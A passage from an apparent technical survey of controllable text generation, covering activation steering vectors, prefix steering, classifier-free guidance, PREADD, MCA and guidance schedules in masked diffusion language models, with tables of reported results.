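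A likely reason is that "hooray" has to appear only once. The vector is an average over texts that differ mainly in that word, and adding it everywhere doesn't indicate where the word should go. A written prompt can name the word, and the model can then put it where it fits. Xu and colleagues suggest that this sensitivity to detail helps explain why prompting did so well in AxBench, which includes many narrow concepts.

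For broad targets, a stronger steering vector increased the concept's presence in the output, but past a certain point fluency and instruction-following fell, so a moderate strength gave the best overall score.

### Steering through a long story

Most of these tests use short replies, but Wei, Cayley and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon*, needed control over hundreds of passages for an art installation based on Joseph Conrad's novella *Typhoon*. An artist rated the storminess of the book's 529 paragraphs on the Beaufort wind scale, from 0 (calm) to 12 (hurricane). Llama 3.2 3B then had to write a new story with the same rise and fall in storminess, continuing from its own recent passages.

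The researchers compared four ways of writing the story. Without control, the model continued it. With prompting, they stated the desired Beaufort level and gave a new description of the sea for every passage. For static steering, they used the difference between the average hidden states in calm and stormy paragraphs, with a layer and strength suited to the desired level. With adaptive steering, the model wrote several versions of each passage, and they kept the one whose hidden states best matched that level, according to a small trained model called a *probe*.

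| | Correlation with the intended arc | Degenerate passages |
|---|---|---|
| No control | – | 50% |
| Written prompt | 0.36 | 44% |
| Static steering | 0.80 | 65% |
| Adaptive steering | 0.96 | 58% |

Steering followed the arc far better than prompting. The probe both selected and scored the adaptive passages, so the 0.96 is partly circular. But the artist's ratings of shuffled passages showed a similar gap, with correlations of 0.88 for adaptive steering and 0.29 for prompting. Static steering is the fairer comparison with prompting because adaptive steering could also choose among several drafts.

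The prompt may have done badly because at least ten earlier passages weakened its influence. A model in the middle of a storm scene tends to continue the storm, even when the latest instruction is to describe calm seas. A steering vector is applied at each token, so earlier text does not dilute its effect in the same way.

Better control again came with worse text. The degenerate passages included repeated words, characters from an unrelated story and sudden offers of help in the model's assistant voice. Rejecting candidates that a second probe classified as degenerate cut the number of such passages by half to two-thirds in the runs with the longest context, but across the runs that used one passage per paragraph, the correlation with the arc fell from 0.96 to 0.79. The rate of degenerate passages was also high without any control, which shows that a small model continuing from its own output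 produces degenerate text even when nobody steers it.

### Making a vector act more like a prompt

Written prompts, like steering vectors, change a model's hidden states, so researchers can measure the effects of both in the same terms. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) had a model write a reply with a prompt that asked for a trait such as sycophancy. They then ran the same reply through the model without that request and subtracted the two sets of hidden states, token by token, to isolate the prompt's effect. The effect was strong at some tokens and almost absent at others, whereas an ordinary steering vector is applied with equal strength at every token.

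Their method, Prompt Steering Replacement, lets the model's current hidden state determine the strength:

h ← h + α · λ(h) · w, where λ(h) = max(0, h · u + b)

Training sets the vectors w and u and the number b to bring the steered hidden states as close as possible to the prompted ones. If h · u + b is negative at some token, the method does not steer that token. In the tests on traits, the researchers trained only on coherent replies in which the prompt had worked. This filtering could let the method surpass the prompt it imitates.

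On one set of AxBench concepts for each model, the results were as follows.

| | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, one layer | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Trained constant vectors, every layer | 0.783 | 1.053 |
| Trained vectors with varying strength, every layer | 0.871 | 1.120 |
| Written prompt | 0.731 | 1.075 |

The full method beat the written prompt on both models, although its replies on the smaller one were noticeably less relevant to the question. Varying the strength explains only part of the improvement over the difference of means. Constant vectors did nearly as well once the researchers trained them to imitate a prompt and used them in every layer. Heyman and Vandeputte suggest that later layers may redistribute the effect of a constant vector to the appropriate tokens.

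Varying the strength mattered more when steering a single layer. On a test of formatting instructions, it raised Gemma 2 9B's success rate from 13.4 to 66.1 per cent, still below the 85.7 per cent achieved with a written prompt. Combining this steering with the prompt gave 93.1 per cent and left coherence almost unchanged, though coherence fell on some other models. These gains require a training run for each attribute, which removes much of the original simplicity of a steering vector.

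Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, propose a simpler remedy, which is to stop steering early. A prompt influences the whole reply without being repeated at each token. Their method, Prefix Steering, adds an ordinary steering vector at the last token of the prompt, and sometimes at the next few, then lets the model write the rest without steering.

They support the idea with a result about a single attention head. Adding a token to the prompt gives the head one more key and value to combine. Under certain conditions, changing an existing token's key and value can have exactly the same effect on the head's output. The proof holds the other hidden states fixed, so it does not show that a vector can replace a prompt when a whole model generates text freely. But the result makes it plausible that a change at one position can influence later tokens through attention, as a prompt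 does.

A shorter push may need to be stronger. If a program would steer a set of positions S with strength λ, the matching strength for steering only position j is approximately

β = λ · (total attention to the positions in S) / (attention to position j)

If four positions receive equal attention and each would get a push of 0.1, a single push in their place should be 0.4. This formula matches the effect on attention but may not give the best text, because matching a longer intervention can also reproduce its damage.

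Zhu and Zhu tested the method on Qwen3 and OLMo 3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, using tasks that covered safety, sentiment, politeness and two ways of formatting the answer to a mathematics problem. Steering one to five tokens often kept much of the control of continuous steering and preserved more accuracy on exam or mathematics questions. Early steering affected an answer's format even when the answer came after a long stretch of reasoning. Stopping the edits early had also reduced the loops in PPLM's text. Continuous steering gave stronger control in some cases, and the tests measured accuracy rather than fluency.

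Prompting did well on sentiment, politeness and putting the answer in a box, the usual format for mathematics. Steering did better on safety and on getting the answer in plain text. Zhu and Zhu suggest that prompting works less well when it goes against the model's default behavior, and that steering can help in those cases.

### Degrees and combinations in written requests

The strength of a steering vector is a number, but a written prompt can only describe the degree wanted. *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both* (Labroo, Sheth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could follow such descriptions by asking for six attributes at five levels, from none to the maximum, in arguments, stories and descriptions of data. GPT-4.1 compared the resulting texts in pairs to rank them by how strongly they showed each attribute.

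The score is the rank correlation between the requested and judged orders. A perfect order scores 1, and swapping two neighbouring levels lowers it to 0.9. In a second test, the prompt also set a level for another attribute, chosen at random for each text. The results for stories were as follows.

| | Llama 3.2 11B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humour alone | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
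| Humour, with persuasiveness also set | 0.33 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| Persuasiveness alone | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Persuasiveness, with humour also set | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Clarity alone | 0.45 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Clarity, with politeness also set | −0.07 | 0.29 | 0.64 |

For most single attributes, the models got the order nearly right. But a model can get the order perfectly right and still control the attribute only coarsely. If a request for slight humour produces a text full of jokes and each higher level adds one more joke, the correlation is still 1. The test shows that a model can write a funnier text on request, but not that it can produce a chosen degree of humour.

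In some tasks, clarity was hard to control even when it was the only attribute being controlled. For arguments, the correlation was −0.02 for Llama, 0.52 for Gemma and 0.65 for Qwen. Instruction-tuned models usually write clearly, so a request for an unclear argument goes against their default behavior, much like the request for plain-text answers in Zhu and Zhu's experiment.

Adding another attribute usually made control worse, even though Labroo and colleagues chose pairs that people can specify separately. The loss differed greatly between models. When the prompt also set persuasiveness, the correlation for humour in stories fell by 0.48 for Llama but only 0.04 for Qwen. Much of the interference therefore comes from the model and not from the attributes, though some may be unavoidable, since a joke can weaken an argument and blunt wording can make it clearer.

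## Methods that use prompts as the guide at decoding time

The guided decoding methods described so far mostly need a discriminator, a pair of fine-tuned models or a trained value estimate. A model that responds to written prompts can guide decoding without further training. The program runs the model twice on the text so far, once with a control prompt in front and once without. The difference between the two sets of logits measures how much each token signals the attribute. After "The painting was", a prompt that asks for enthusiasm might double the probability of "lovely", halve that of "stolen" and hardly change that of "in".

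The program then multiplies this difference by a control strength. GeDi and DExperts use a similar difference but compute it with models fine-tuned for the purpose, and Air-Decoding computes it with one model and two learned prefixes.

### Classifier-free guidance

Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, adapted a method from image generation to language models. They wanted to keep a prompt from losing influence as the text grows, a problem that DTPA addresses by increasing attention to the prefix. For a prompt c and a strength γ, the new logit of a token is

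log p(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁) + γ · [log p(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁, c) − log p(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁)]

The formula follows from the one in the first section, p(x) · p(a|x)^ω, with the prompt in place of the attribute and γ in place of ω:

p(x) · p(c|x)^γ

Here p(c|x) is the probability that c was the prompt, given the text x. A discriminator would have to estimate it, but Bayes' rule expresses it in terms of probabilities that the language model already provides:

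p(c|x) = p(x|c) · p(c) / p(x)

Since p(c) is the same for every text, it drops out, which leaves

p(x) · [p(x|c) / p(x)]^γ = p(x|c)^γ / p(x)^(γ−1)

Applying this to one token at a time and taking logarithms gives the formula for the logits. At γ = 0 the prompt has no effect, and γ = 1 is ordinary prompting. Larger values exaggerate the prompt's effect, but the token-by-token version then only approximates the formula for whole texts, because the program rescales the probabilities at each step by a factor that depends on the text so far.

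As an invented example, suppose that only three tokens can follow "The painting was", and the prompt asks for enthusiasm.

| | Without the prompt | With the prompt (γ = 1) | γ = 1.5 | γ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sold | 90% | 50% | 24.9% | 0.01% |
| lovely | 9.999% | 49.9% | 74.4% | 5.8% |
| yay | 0.001% | 0.1% | 0.7% | 94.2% |

The prompt makes "lovely" five times as probable and "yay" a hundred times as probable. At γ = 1.5, the text becomes more enthusiastic and "yay" is still rare. Each further unit of γ multiplies the two words' unnormalized probabilities by 5 and 100 again, so "yay" overtakes "lovely" at a γ of about 3.1. High control strengths cause the same attribute collapse with discriminators.

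In real models, unsuitable tokens can also have the largest ratios. Sanchez and colleagues gave a model the prompt "The dragon flew over Paris, France" and ranked its vocabulary by the difference in logits. Most of the top-ranked tokens were sensible, such as "dragon" and "Cathedral", but the top five after "flew" included the fragments "ukong" and "skelet".

### What moderate guidance gains

Sanchez and colleagues tested how well guidance made a small chatbot, GPT4All-J, follow instructions such as answering in a sad tone. The chatbot's default instruction asked only for an appropriate response. They used this default in the second run instead of leaving the prompt out, so the difference in logits isolated the request for sadness. A prompt used this way is called a *negative prompt*.

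At a guidance strength of γ = 3, people preferred the guided answer to the ordinary one 75 per cent of the time for following the instruction and 52 per cent of the time for relevance to the user's question. Relevance declined only at γ = 4 and above. The study collected 611 votes across six strengths, about 100 for each, and voters did not rate fluency.

On tasks with a correct answer, the best guidance strengths were lower. A 350-million-parameter programming model solved 11.0 per cent of problems on the first attempt with ordinary prompting, 11.8 per cent at γ = 1.1 and 8.6 per cent at γ = 2. The share it solved at least once in 100 attempts fell steadily as γ increased, from 22.0 to 17.6 per cent, which suggests that guidance made the attempts more alike. In a separate analysis, guidance reduced the average entropy of the next-token distribution from 5.4 to 4.7.

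Running the model twice also roughly doubles the computation. Sanchez and colleagues compared guided models with unguided models twice their size on nine benchmarks. They found no significant difference on five, and each approach did better on two of the other four.

### PREADD: pushing away from a prompt

The strength can also be negative. Pei, Yang and Klein (2023), in *PREADD*, use the same formula with the strength written as α:

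p(xₜ | r, x₁…xₜ₋₁)^α · p(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁)^(1−α)

Here r is a sentence placed before the opening text. To make a model less toxic, r states that the following text is threatening or contains profane language, and α is set to −1. Suppose a swear word has a probability of 1 per cent without r and 4 per cent with it. Its new weight is 0.01² / 0.04, or 0.0025, a quarter of its original probability. A word whose probability r does not change keeps its weight.

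The experiments used OPT-6.7B, a base model from 2022. For toxicity, the model continued 1,000 random openings and 1,000 highly toxic ones. For gender bias, it chose a pronoun for people in 40 occupations, and the score is the average distance between the probability of a female pronoun and one half. For sentiment, it continued film reviews with the opposite opinion, at α = 2. The written prompt for sentiment was the same sentence that PREADD used. The prompts against toxicity and bias were negated versions, such as "The following text does not exhibit gender stereotypes."

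| | Toxicity, random openings | Toxicity, toxic openings | Gender bias | Turned negative | Turned positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0.152 | 0.375 | 0.201 | 16.8% | 14.1% |
| Written prompt | 0.200 | 0.441 | 0.254 | 30.7% | 36.5% |
| FUDGE | 0.128 | 0.355 | 0.201 | 53.2% | 55.1% |
| PREADD | 0.134 | 0.299 | 0.157 | 63.1% | 62.4% |

The negated prompts made toxicity and bias worse. A base model has not learned to treat "does not contain profane language" as a request, and mentioning profanity may make it more likely. PREADD only needs the model to recognise what toxic text is like, because it handles the negation by subtraction. FUDGE did about as well as PREADD on random openings but worse on toxic ones. It had no effect on gender bias, probably because its discriminator had only 792 training examples for that task.

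The average makes the gender result look clearer than it is. PREADD raised the probability of a female pronoun for 33 of the 40 occupations, including some where it was already above one half, such as hairdressers (from 0.70 to 0.75). The average improved mainly because the model had favoured male pronouns for most occupations. The sentence about stereotypes seems to have made male pronouns more probable in general, and subtracting its effect made them less probable.

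The example shows that these methods, like prompting, depend on how well the model interprets the prompt. If a prompt hardly changes the model's predictions, the methods have little to amplify at any reasonable strength. If the model misinterprets the prompt, as OPT did with the negated sentences, a higher strength would presumably amplify the mistake.

Like other decoding-time methods, these methods have an adjustable control strength, which can be set too high. Pei and colleagues measured both effects of this strength, α, using positive values to turn reviews negative and negative values to reduce toxicity after toxic openings.

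| Size of α | Turned negative | Perplexity | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.2% | 56.0 | 0.299 | 69.1 |
| 2 | 63.1% | 68.4 | 0.274 | 83.3 |
| 3 | 46.6% | 88.3 | 0.236 | 96.6 |
| 4 | 41.3% | 129.8 | 0.230 | 139.0 |
| 5 | 47.8% | 194.4 | 0.213 | 198.4 |

Above α = 2, both sentiment control and fluency deteriorated. The success rate settled near one half, possibly because a two-way classifier must label even nonsense as positive or negative. Toxicity kept falling, but nonsense is rarely toxic, so the lowest toxicity scores do not indicate better control.

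PREADD is identical to ordinary prompting at α = 1, yet its success rate here is 41.2 per cent, compared with 30.7 per cent for the written prompt in the main comparison. Some difference in procedure must explain the gap, so the increase from 41.2 to 63.1 per cent is a safer estimate of the gain from raising α above 1.

At the recommended strengths, fluency fell moderately. When crowdworkers judged continuations of toxic openings, PREADD reduced the share they called toxic from 56.0 to 43.8 per cent and the share they called fluent from 61.5 to 56.5 per cent, though the drop in fluency was not statistically significant. Pei and colleagues sampled from the whole vocabulary, but suggest that top-k or top-p filtering before guidance, which DExperts also uses, would remove the nonsensical tokens that high strengths promote.

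### MCA: expert and adversarial prompts for several objectives

A user may want a chatbot to balance several qualities, such as helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. *Unlocking Decoding-time Controllability* (Fu, Hou and colleagues, 2024) proposes MCA, a method that gives each quality an *expert prompt* that encourages it and an *adversarial prompt* that encourages its opposite.

The prompts come from an automatic search. A language model writes several responses to each of a set of questions, and a reward model scores them for the chosen quality. The language model then uses the best responses as examples for writing higher-scoring ones, and the worst as examples for writing lower-scoring ones. The scores change little after about three rounds. A commercial language model then compares the highest- and lowest-scoring responses and writes an instruction for producing each kind.

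During generation, each token gets a weight that combines the objectives:

Σᵢ wᵢ · p(xₜ | zᵢ⁺, x₁…xₜ₋₁) / p(xₜ | zᵢ⁻, x₁…xₜ₋₁)

Here zᵢ⁺ and zᵢ⁻ are the two prompts for objective i, and the user's weights wᵢ add up to 1. The user can change the weights without retraining the model, but each objective requires two passes through the model per token.

The formula adds the weighted ratios instead of multiplying them, so a high ratio for one objective can outweigh a low ratio for another. Suppose two objectives each have a weight of 0.5. A token with ratios of 10 for helpfulness and 0.5 for harmlessness scores 5.25, while a token with a ratio of 3 for both scores 3. Multiplying the ratios would have favoured the second token, by 9 to 5.

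Unlike classifier-free guidance, the formula also has no separate factor for a token's ordinary probability. A common token and a rare one both have a ratio of 1 if each is as probable under the expert prompt as under the adversarial prompt. MCA therefore relies on a cut-off that keeps only tokens at least a tenth as probable as the most probable token under the expert prompt.

Fu and colleagues tested MCA on Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, and Llama 2 7B. With one objective at a time, it raised the base Llama model's helpfulness score from 0.47 to 1.03 on one dataset and its harmlessness score from −0.17 to −0.03. The gains were smaller when the model had already been trained for each quality with reinforcement learning: helpfulness rose from 2.68 to 2.86 and harmlessness from 2.77 to 2.80. With two objectives, varying their weights produced a range of compromises. Leaving out the adversarial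 prompts gave worse results throughout that range, so contrasting good prompts with adversarial ones worked better than mixing good prompts alone.

The evaluation of MCA relied mainly on reward model scores. Because MCA also uses reward models to find its prompts, the evaluation may be partly circular. The scores also do not measure how much fluency the method loses.

### Strength in masked diffusion language models

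Some of the most detailed evidence on guidance strength comes from *masked diffusion language models*. These models start with a row of blanks and predict a token for every blank at once, instead of writing from left to right. The program fills in the most confident predictions, and the model predicts the remaining blanks again. Guidance works as before, by comparing predictions with and without the prompt.

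Zhou, Wang and Van de Cruys (2026), in *Commitment Before Realization*, tested nine guidance strengths on LLaDA, an instruction-tuned diffusion model with eight billion parameters. Their strength w measures only the guidance added to ordinary prompting, so w = 0 is prompting alone and w = 4 corresponds to γ = 5. Success below means having the right sentiment, the right length or all five required keywords. They computed perplexity with GPT-2.

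| w | Sentiment: success | Perplexity | Length: success | Perplexity | Keywords: success | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59% | 84 | 33% | 255 | 32% | 38 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 31 | 88% | 121 | 65% | 30 |
| 1 | 65% | 36 | 79% | 125 | 66% | 36 |
| 2 | 64% | 53 | 81% | 257 | 62% | 50 |
| 4 | 58% | 132 | 57% | 1,364 | 60% | 110 |

Weak guidance improved control and lowered perplexity, so there was no trade-off on these measures until guidance became stronger. On all seven tasks with perplexity measurements, perplexity was lowest at w = 0.5. At w = 4, it was between 3.6 and 11.2 times that minimum, and success had usually fallen too. However, part of the initial drop in perplexity may come from guidance concentrating probability on fewer tokens, as a lower temperature does, without making the text more readable.

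The averages also hide differences between prompts. Across 13 tasks, 62 per cent of prompts needed guidance to succeed reliably and 23 per cent succeeded without it. Strong guidance worsened the results for another 9 per cent.

Zhou and colleagues explain why guidance can do harm. They prove that a small amount of guidance at one step changes the expected value of the unfinished text (its chance of success without further guidance) in proportion to the covariance between the difference in logits for each possible next token and the value after that token. Guidance therefore helps or hurts depending on whether the prompt favours tokens that lead towards success or away from it. FUDGE trains a classifier to estimate this value, but the difference in logits is not trained to match it.

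### Changing the strength during generation

Most of the benefit of guidance came early in generation. For each prompt, Zhou and colleagues looked for the earliest point at which they could switch guidance off with little loss. Stopping there lowered the success rate by at most three percentage points on any of the 13 tasks, although more than half of the text was typically still blank. Steering vectors applied only to the first few tokens of a reply also kept much of their control.

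Stopping early also lowered perplexity on 11 of the 12 tasks where it could be compared. For sentiment, perplexity fell from 55 to 35, while success rose from 66.6 to 70.8 per cent. However, finding the right moment to stop took many trial continuations per prompt. On three kinds of task, switching all prompts off at the same moment lowered success by 9.5 to 13.4 points compared with timing each one individually.

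*Guidance Is Not a Hyperparameter* learns one schedule of strengths for each task. A small network chooses a strength between 0 and 3, on the same scale as w, at 30 points during generation. It receives a reward only at the end, based on control, perplexity and, for rewriting tasks, how well the text keeps the original content. Averaging the network's choices over many texts gives a fixed schedule for new prompts. The table compares learned schedules with the best constant strength and two simple schedules.

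| | Length: success | Perplexity | Negative to positive: success | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant strength | 76.0% | 301.9 | 32.8% | 137.2 |
| Linear increase | 85.4% | 374.8 | 38.0% | 301.3 |
| Linear decrease | 65.6% | 396.5 | 27.0% | 98.7 |
| Learned schedule | 92.8% | 205.6 | 40.2% | 110.1 |

For length and keywords, the learned guidance strength rises in the first half of generation and then falls. For sentiment, it starts high and declines. These schedules fit the finding that guidance matters most early, but the simple decreasing schedule gave poor control, which shows that the exact shape matters too. Perplexity improved partly because it was part of the training reward. For keywords, the learned schedule raised success only slightly over a constant strength, from 71.4 to 74.6 per cent, and lowered perplexity from 61.3 to 56.2.

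### Filling in several guided tokens together

Diffusion models can save time by filling in several blanks at once, but they predict each blank separately. If a name could be "New York" or "Los Angeles", filling in both words at once can produce "New Angeles".

Thaker, MacDonald and Vidal (2026) found in *FastGuide* that guidance from the gradient of a reward model, instead of from a prompt, makes such clashes more common. They examined pairs of tokens that the program would have filled in together and counted a clash when placing the first token made the second much less probable. The average text had 1.04 clashes without guidance and 2.47 with it, and the share of prompts with at least one clash rose from 58 to 90 per cent. In one example, a model calculated a distance correctly without guidance, but with guidance it wrote 5² in place of 8² and carried the error through to the answer.

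Prompt-based guidance seems to cause a similar problem. When Zhou and colleagues filled in four tokens at a time instead of one, perplexity rose from 123 to 301 with guidance on throughout, but only from 85 to 107 when they switched guidance off at a point specific to each prompt.

Thaker and colleagues found that the model's own predictions need updating after each token, but the guidance can stay the same for a group of tokens. Their method, FastGuide, computes the guidance once for eight blanks and fills them in one by one. After each, it partially updates the model's predictions, which takes little compute, and it leaves a blank for later if the updated prediction is uncertain. A language model scored responses from the diffusion model Dream out of 5 on a benchmark of chat, coding, mathematics and safety questions. Recomputing everything for each token gave an average score of 4.15, filling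 in groups of tokens at once gave 3.61, and FastGuide gave 4.04 in about a quarter of the time of full recomputation.
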